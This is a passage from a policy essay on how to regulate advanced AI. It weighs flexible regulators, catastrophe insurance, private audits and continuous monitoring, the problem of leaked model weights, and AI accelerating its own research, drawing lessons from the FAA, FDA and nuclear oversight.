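*From Turing to Tomorrow* recommends a regulator that can revise its requirements as AI changes. This became legally harder in the United States in 2024, when the Supreme Court ended courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. AI Now advises Congress to state explicitly which terms the regulator may define. That freedom also carries a risk, as the Civil Aeronautics Board's long exclusion of new airlines showed.

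Insurance could adjust faster, since an insurer can change its price or conditions when a policy comes up for renewal. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks a broad requirement to carry insurance would be the wrong approach and prefers a narrow one that covers only catastrophes, ideally through a single mutual insurer that the developers would own together. Each developer would then lose money if another was careless, which should encourage them to watch each other, as nuclear operators do through their institute.

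Developers are unlikely to set up such an insurer unless the government requires insurance. The insurer would also have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate premiums. And because insurers pay only up to a limit, regulation would still have to address the worst disasters, as Shavell's theory suggests.

Private auditors could work quickly too, but their findings may not last. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing the system. They want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true, with continuous monitoring between full audits. They also describe four levels of audit and admit that the two most rigorous are not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level.

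The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* says that AI safety claims still rest entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by assessors they choose. This is a slight exaggeration, because the government's center also runs voluntary tests. Auditors would help most if a regulator could check their work. The FAA had too few people to do this properly at Boeing.

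### Copying and self-improvement

AI raises some problems that the older regulators never faced. The FAA can ground an airplane because the airplane is in one place. If someone publishes or steals a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall every copy. Hatz notes that this has no direct nuclear parallel. The FDA can have border officials hold a suspect drug, but those officials cannot stop a download, so an American license would do little about a dangerous model that a foreign company gave away.

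A model that runs only on its developer's computers is easier to withdraw than an airplane, because the developer can switch it off for everyone at once. The case for approval before release is much stronger when a company plans to publish the model's weights, because it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

Officials knew too little about steamboat boilers and reactor cooling systems until the government paid for experiments, so the difficulty of understanding AI is less new than people often suggest. Ignorance about a technology is a reason to give its regulator its own research budget rather than to go without a regulator.

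AI's role in its own development is harder to plan for. Nuclear regulators could assume that human engineers would need years to design a new generation of reactors, but AI already does a growing share of the research at leading AI companies. If this makes progress much faster, a developer could train and use several generations of models internally between annual audits. Resident inspectors, like those at nuclear plants, would see more of this work than visiting auditors. But even they might be unable to follow research done by AI systems around the clock, so the regulator would probably need AI systems of its own and some way to tell whether it could trust them.
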